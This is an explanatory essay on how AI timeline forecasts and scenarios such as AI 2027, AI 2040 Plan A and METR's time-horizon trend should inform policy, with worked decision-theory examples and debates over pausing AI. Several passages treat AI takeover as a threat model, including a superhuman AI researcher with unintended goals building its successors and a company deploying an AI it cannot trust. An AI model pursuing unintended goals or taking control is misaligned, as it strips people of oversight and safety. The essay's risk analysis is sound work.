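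The wording of a probability also matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. Only 25% made this mistake when asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, and 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. A scenario could present its probabilities the same way, as counts out of 100 imagined futures with the same starting point. If AI becomes a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 in 25 of those futures, then at most 25 can include both that result and an earlier theft of a leading model by China.

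Scenario writers should mark guesses where they appear, so that readers do not give the 2028 election result as much weight as the computing power figures. Symbols in the margin could distinguish extrapolations, judgements, and details invented to keep the story going. One reader of the January correction recommended a fixed vocabulary for degrees of confidence, so that "likely" always means the same range of probabilities.

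Competing scenarios would help readers see which events depend on the author's choices, but few good ones exist so far. Tetlock's research on experts also shows that considering many scenarios can make every outcome seem probable. Anyone who collects scenarios should therefore ask readers to assign them probabilities that add up to 100%, including a share for futures that nobody has written about.

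Every revision should include its date, the forecaster, the event being forecast, and whether the figure is a most likely year, a median or the raw output of a model. Those details would have prevented most of the mistakes in the January 2026 coverage. The AI Futures Project's correction now has a line at the top directing readers to the April update, so that they don't mistake the January dates for current ones. Titles are much harder to revise, and some readers will no doubt take the title of the project's recommended plan, *AI 2040*, for a forecast too.

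## How scenarios should enter decisions

People who have to act on a scenario often don't need to know exactly how likely it is, only whether it is likelier than some threshold. If a preparation costs C and would avert a loss of L should the scenario come true, it is worth making when the scenario's probability p is high enough that:

p > C / L

Suppose a government could pay $200 million for a team that tests whether new AI systems can attack hospitals and power grids. If AI automates AI research by the end of 2028, the team's warnings would avert $10 billion of damage. The team is then worth funding if the probability of that future is above 0.2/10, or 2%. An official who puts the probability at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 60% should both fund the team, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. If the team cost $4 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and they would need to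 resolve it.

Preparation also has effects if the scenario does not come true. If B is its net benefit in that case, the threshold becomes (C − B)/(L − B). If the team would be worth $150 million anyway because it also finds flaws in ordinary software, its threshold is only about 0.5%. B can also be negative. Suppose strict licensing rules cost as much as the team and avert the same damage, but would drive away $5 billion of useful AI work if the scenario did not come true. Their threshold is 5.2/15, or about 35%.

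People easily forget the harm from premature rules. Sarma and colleagues point out that this harm is spread thinly, while an AI disaster would be vivid and the failure to prepare obvious. Start-ups can't afford to comply, and the rules block some defensive uses of AI and prevent an unknown amount of research.

The rule also gives little guidance when the possible loss is enormous. If L is the death of everyone, C/L is close to zero and the rule justifies almost any spending on safety. But someone who fears permanent Chinese domination can use an equally large L to justify racing to build AI first. To choose between safety spending and racing, a government has to estimate how much each would change the chance of each disaster.

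A simple rule is to approve a plan if it costs less than the damage it is expected to avert, but this ignores that the plan can change the scenario's probability. Suppose a secret military AI programme costs $200 million and would cut the damage from $10 billion to $6 billion. Under the rule, it is worth funding if the scenario's probability is above 5% ($200 million divided by $4 billion), so an official who puts the probability at 20% would approve it. But if rival countries respond with programmes of their own and the probability rises to 35%, the expected total cost is $2.3 billion with the programme (0.35 × 6 + 0.2), compared with $2 billion without it (0.2 × 10).

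### Asking what a choice would change

Sarma and colleagues therefore advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to optimise plans around predicted dates. Officials have long made little use of forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't show them whether they could change that chance. Forecasters could help by answering conditional questions. "When will AI automate AI research?" is less useful to a trade ministry than "How would the date, and the American lead over China, change if we tightened chip exports next year?"

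According to the RAND report, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did its primary drafting. Human researchers directed the models, checked the facts and revised the text. Readers can still judge the report's advice by its arguments, but the disclosure matters more for its summaries of expert opinion, because readers have to trust that someone weighed the underlying literature.

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on timing. Technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. They want officials to say openly which date a timing-dependent policy assumes. They also concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations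 they recommend would not be ready in time.

### Triggers that leave time to act

Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI has been shown to be capable of, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. They would tie help for workers to observed effects, such as lost jobs and falling wages. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

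The report's proposed triggers include AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research and AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own. At either point, officials would have to revise plans that assume AGI is far away. But the report warns against tying automatic responses to such events. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

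One official could say that the second trigger, the multiweek one, is a few doublings away and another that it is still far off, because METR's trend and OpenAI's own records give time horizons more than a hundred times apart. A usable trigger needs a named test, a success rate and someone outside the AI companies to run the test. It should also specify who has to respond and by when, because officials can easily ignore a trigger that only starts a discussion.

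Triggers also have to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a government fears what AI will do once it can complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) and decides to act when it can complete week-long ones (40 hours). The gap is about two doublings, which gives the government 14 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months and eight months if it doubles every four. That may be enough time to tighten security at a few companies, but not to create new unemployment insurance, which Sarma and colleagues expect to take years of legislative and administrative work. The government would have to build the insurance system beforehand and use the trigger only to start payments.

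Being able to prepare later can be worth a lot of money. An official who gives the scenario a 30% probability should not yet pay for the $4 billion preparation discussed earlier, because its threshold is 40%. But she might think there is a one in four chance that next year's evidence will raise her probability to 75%, and that otherwise it will fall to 15%. At 75%, preparing would be worth 0.75 × $10 billion − $4 billion, or $3.5 billion. A one in four chance of that is worth $875 million today, provided that preparing next year would still avert the damage. She should be willing to pay up to that amount to keep the option open, for instance by drafting laws and training inspectors.

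### Plans that do well enough in many futures

These calculations all need a probability. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed an approach called robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on a probability. The analyst uses a computer to generate many possible futures, often thousands, and tests each plan in all of them. The aim is to find a plan that does acceptably in most of them, even if it is the best in none. The analyst then looks for the futures in which the plan fails, changes the plan and tests it again.

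A common measure of failure is regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result that any plan achieves in the same future. The table shows invented losses in billions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | AI research automated by 2028 | By 2035 | After 2045 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme now | 20 (0) | 25 (13) | 30 (30) | 30 |
| Gradual build-up | 45 (25) | 12 (0) | 8 (8) | 25 |
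| Do nothing | 100 (80) | 40 (28) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Gradual build-up with a trigger for emergency measures | 30 (10) | 13 (1) | 9 (9) | 10 |

The gradual plan with a trigger comes close to the best plan in every future, though it is never the best itself. Officials still need to estimate probabilities, but rough estimates are enough. If the two later futures are equally likely, the emergency programme beats the gradual plan with a trigger only when the chance of automation by 2028 is above about 62%. An official who puts that chance at 20% and one who puts it at 50% can agree on the same plan.

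The result depends on which futures the analyst includes. Adding a future in which AI kills everyone would give almost every plan an enormous worst-case regret, and the method would favour whichever plan does best in that one future. An analyst who leaves it out is assuming that it can't happen. The analyst also has to guess the losses, and the last plan's advantage here comes from assuming that the trigger works.

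The Government Office for Science recommends a simpler version, in which British officials test a policy by hand against the Office's five scenarios for 2030. They ask where the policy fails and which changes would help in more than one scenario. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so officials can add their own policy and see what difference it makes. Officials can also test a policy against shocks, including the failure of another policy they were relying on. For example, a system of safety checks might fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose AI in all its applications.

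The health department used this approach with only the three scenarios that had the most capable AI, because it treated advanced AI as given. It then asked how well the health system would deploy and govern such AI, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry. This is a good way to find weaknesses in a plan for advanced AI. But a plan that does well in all three scenarios could still waste money if AI progress slows, and the department left out both scenarios in which that happens.

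### Acting on a flawed model

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, drew a similar lesson from the faults he had found. He objected most to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models", which he had seen happen with AI 2027. He advised them to look for plans that survive extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if they were wrong.

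A blogger who works on AI governance accepted titotal's technical criticisms but replied that doing nothing is also a bet, usually on the unstated assumption that next year will resemble this one. Most people have done almost nothing about AI, so titotal's warning about overreaction applies to a small minority. The decisions that titotal warned about also seemed mostly reversible. Someone who saves less for a few years or puts off having children is hedging moderately. A computer science student who drops out to work at a safety nonprofit will probably be fine if AGI takes 30 years.

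titotal's supporters had a good answer to part of this. A formal model can be worse than none because its numbers give it authority. One of them cited a paper on government debt that helped to justify austerity across Europe in the 2010s and became much less convincing after someone corrected a spreadsheet error. Another participant countered that intuition has no special status either, and that people should compare it with the formal model and use whichever is better. Someone who rejects AI 2027's model still has to decide how likely AGI is by 2030, and titotal had not given a figure.

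The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An action that backfires badly has a large negative B in the threshold formula, so it needs a high probability to justify it. A flawed model is a poor basis for such a high probability, but it may be enough to show that the chance is above 2%. The student's decision therefore needs less support from the model than a decision to spend her parents' retirement savings would.

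The reply's other argument is harder to reconcile with titotal's advice. In AI governance, the best plan if AGI comes early may be very different from the best plan if it comes late, and there may be no good compromise between them. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might try to join the current administration now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert. The invented values below illustrate the problem.

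| Career plan | Value if AGI comes soon | Value if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Join the administration now | 10 | 2 |
| Build expertise for a decade | 1 | 8 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 |

At a 40% chance of early AGI, both specialised plans are worth 5.2 on average. The first is better above that probability and the second below it. The compromise is never the best on average, although it has the best worst case. Someone in this position has to consider when AGI will arrive, and even a rough forecast may determine which plan she should choose. But if the compromise were worth 6 whether AGI came early or late, it would be the best plan for anyone whose probability of early AGI is between about 29% and 50%. So people should try to find better compromises before dismissing robust plans.

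### Which years to work for

Unlike one person, a community can have some members plan for early AGI and others for late AGI. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recommends this approach because his probability distribution for AGI's arrival date is wide. He thinks governments and universities prepare too little for early AGI, while people who already work on AI safety may be planning too heavily around it.

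Ord illustrates the value of slow projects with a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. If that is still several times the value of the author's next best project, the author should write the book. Ord estimates that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have much effect should stick with it about half the time.

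He also warns against tailoring plans too closely to the present. By 2035 there will be another president and perhaps other leading companies, and China may make its own advanced chips. People who gave up some of their principles to win over today's leaders would then have gained little from it.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the forecast. Under the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, a five-year book started now would keep at most 35% to 65% of its value. Ord's forecast has not shifted nearly as much. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview, reports that he thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away, though he found an intelligence explosion credible. But he agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that work aimed at early AGI has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected.

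One commenter on Ord's essay accepted most of its points but still argued that most people should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also argued that early AGI would be easier to plan for, because the world would be much like today's, and more dangerous, so each person could do more to reduce the danger. He added that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

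The research group Forethought examines this argument in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note in which it expresses limited confidence. Leverage here means how much good a person can do if AGI arrives at a given time. For someone trying to prevent AI from taking over, the calculation is:

value of the work = probability of the timeline × reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

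It is easy to forget that the value of a future without takeover can also vary. Forethought estimates that such a future is 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, mainly because a sudden takeoff could leave a few people in control of the world. It estimates a much lower value for automation by 2045 than by 2035, because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence by then.

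Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points on the 2027 timeline and by one point on the 2035 timeline, and a future without takeover is worth 1.4 times as much on the later one. Multiplying the risk reduction by the value of the future gives 1.5 for the early timeline and 1.4 for the later one, so her work would do slightly more good on the early timeline. But if she assigns a probability of 30% to the early timeline and 40% to the later one, the expected values are 0.45 and 0.56, and she should aim at the later date. If she assigned 40% to both, the early timeline's expected value would rise to 0.60, and she should aim at the earlier date.

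Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on early AGI dates. Funders should focus on somewhat later dates, because new organisations can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away. These conclusions depend partly on judgements about which futures are good, so a reader who worries less about Chinese influence would get different numbers from the same forecast.

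Another of Ord's commenters thought that all this overlooked the option of slowing AI development down. That might be the best hedge, because if AGI comes soon, researchers may not have time to solve whichever problems they choose.

### Writing out what each actor would do

Calls to slow AI down raise the question of who would do it and how everyone else would respond. The AI Futures Project tests such proposals with a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Whoever proposes a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next. They also ask whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. If a government in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why.

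Some proposals turn out to have little content. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find they can't say which countries would vote on what. Other proposals rely on a bad comparison. Retraining helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but in a scenario where AI can do all office work, the workers move to manual jobs, which AI researchers then start automating too.

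A sensible policy can also miss the main problem. The AI Futures Project's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In AI 2027, the leading company has to decide whether to keep using an AI it can't trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind. A liability law might have prevented some earlier harm, but it hardly affects this decision. Supporters of liability can reply that they are more worried about criminals misusing AI, and that courts could still act in that case. The two sides would then be arguing about which future is more likely, which is more productive than arguing about liability in general.

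The method changed the AI Futures Project's own plan. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. But they noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and gave this higher priority in their recommendations.

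One reader objected that governments often act out of pride or whim, and cited American tariffs. A co-author replied that the equilibrium test is only a check. A plan that depends on a president acting against his country's interests has a weakness, but the author can defend it by arguing that this president probably will. Another reader thought the stories contain hidden assumptions about authority, such as who can order a pause and who can overrule that person. Both objections are reasons to assign parts in the story to different people, as the team's tabletop exercises do.

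Passing the test shows only that a policy could work in one future. The AI Futures Project says that attachment to a single scenario may be the method's biggest risk, and recommends writing several with different starting points. For a modest policy, it suggests finding a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how much the author had to change the most likely future to make it matter.

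### What AI 2040 proposes

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the fullest example of scenario scrutiny so far. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, which delays superintelligence by ten years. AI companies have to publish all their research, which lets governments see what is happening and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side accepts that it could lose its computing power if it broke the deal, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction".

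Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend the deal and predict its effects. If governments signed such a deal and AI companies then failed to catch up with one another, that prediction would be wrong.

The case for the plan rests on several beliefs. AI companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and no company will have a long enough lead to slow down safely by itself. If the race continues, humans will lose control or a tiny group will gain control of everyone else. Governments can detect cheating well enough to make a deal last, and they can slow AI mainly by controlling large computing clusters. Most of the technical objections are to the last two beliefs.

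Under Plan A, companies keep adding computing power but may not use it freely for AI research. If the deal collapsed, they could suddenly use all of it for that research, and the takeoff might be faster than if there had never been a deal, a danger Davidson calls "dry tinder". Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of open questions published the day after the scenario, suggests a version that limits computing power instead. The team's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power for research would make the intelligence explosion take six times as long, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times.

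Plan A's open research may also cause a problem, because if somebody discovered a much more efficient way to train AI, the plan would make it available to everyone, including people with modest hardware. A defender replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small group could do little with what it read. The plan also tries to get most improvements from bigger training runs, which governments can limit. If the defender is wrong, governments couldn't undo the mistake by ending the treaty, because the ideas would already be published. A robust version of the plan might therefore let inspectors read sensitive research without making it public.

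Larsen acknowledges that the team's members had different intuitions about covert AI projects and remain very uncertain about them. They considered their analysis of how to organise American regulation especially weak. A reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that the story depends on an unstated assumption that political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence by 2028. He thought that if they did, the American government would probably take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

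Critics also proposed simpler plans, such as halting all advanced AI development and dismantling the factories that make AI chips. One respondent in the same discussion conceded that this might be as good or better, but argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive lead in a world that had given up its chips. Under Plan A, the same project would gain little because everyone else would have advanced AI too.

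Nobody can yet compare these plans fairly. Larsen lists several serious rivals, including an indefinite halt, limits on each country's stock of chips, and a single international AI project. He notes that nobody has publicly worked out any of them in as much detail. A detailed plan will seem to have more problems than a vague one because critics have more to examine. Larsen wants scenarios for the rivals too, including some that his team considers worse but easier to carry out.

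### From a forecast to a pause

AI 2040 scheduled a deal for 2029, but four months after it appeared, its authors expected the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues argued that if this forecast was right, it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development. Ideally, they said, the whole industry would pause first and an international agreement would follow.

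The new date does not lead to a pause by itself. The argument needs several other claims, and not all of them are forecasts.

| Step in the argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development | Forecast of AI progress |
| Companies will not have learned by then how to make it pursue the goals they intend | Forecast of safety research |
| A SAR with the wrong goals that builds its own successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position | Forecast of AI behaviour |
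| China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model | Forecast of security |
| A pause would make a safe outcome more likely | Forecast of politics and research |
| The added safety is worth the delay in AI's benefits | Value judgement |

METR's report is mainly relevant to the first row. It doesn't measure whether companies could control a SAR or whether China would also pause if the United States did. Someone can therefore accept the forecast and reject the pause without contradiction.

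Suppose a reader thinks that a SAR in 2027 would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe if companies race and a 10% chance if they pause first. If she raises her probability of a SAR in 2027 from 20% to 60%, the reduction in overall risk she expects from a pause grows from two percentage points to six. Her neighbour believes that a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead, raising the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 25%. If he makes the same revision, the increase in overall risk he expects from a pause grows from one point to three. The revision makes the decision more important to both of them and widens their disagreement.

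People who disagree about whether to pause AI development could bring their estimates of the danger closer together by studying how well current methods control AI, or by asking Chinese officials what they would do. But even if they agreed that a pause would cut the risk by six percentage points, they would still have to decide whether that justified the delay. Sarma and colleagues observe that two people who accept identical forecasts may choose differently because they have different aims and tolerate different risks. A patient who hopes that AI will find a cure within two years has more to lose from a pause than a healthy neighbour. Forecasters can estimate how long the delay might last, but they cannot tell either person how to weigh the patient's life against a smaller risk to everyone.
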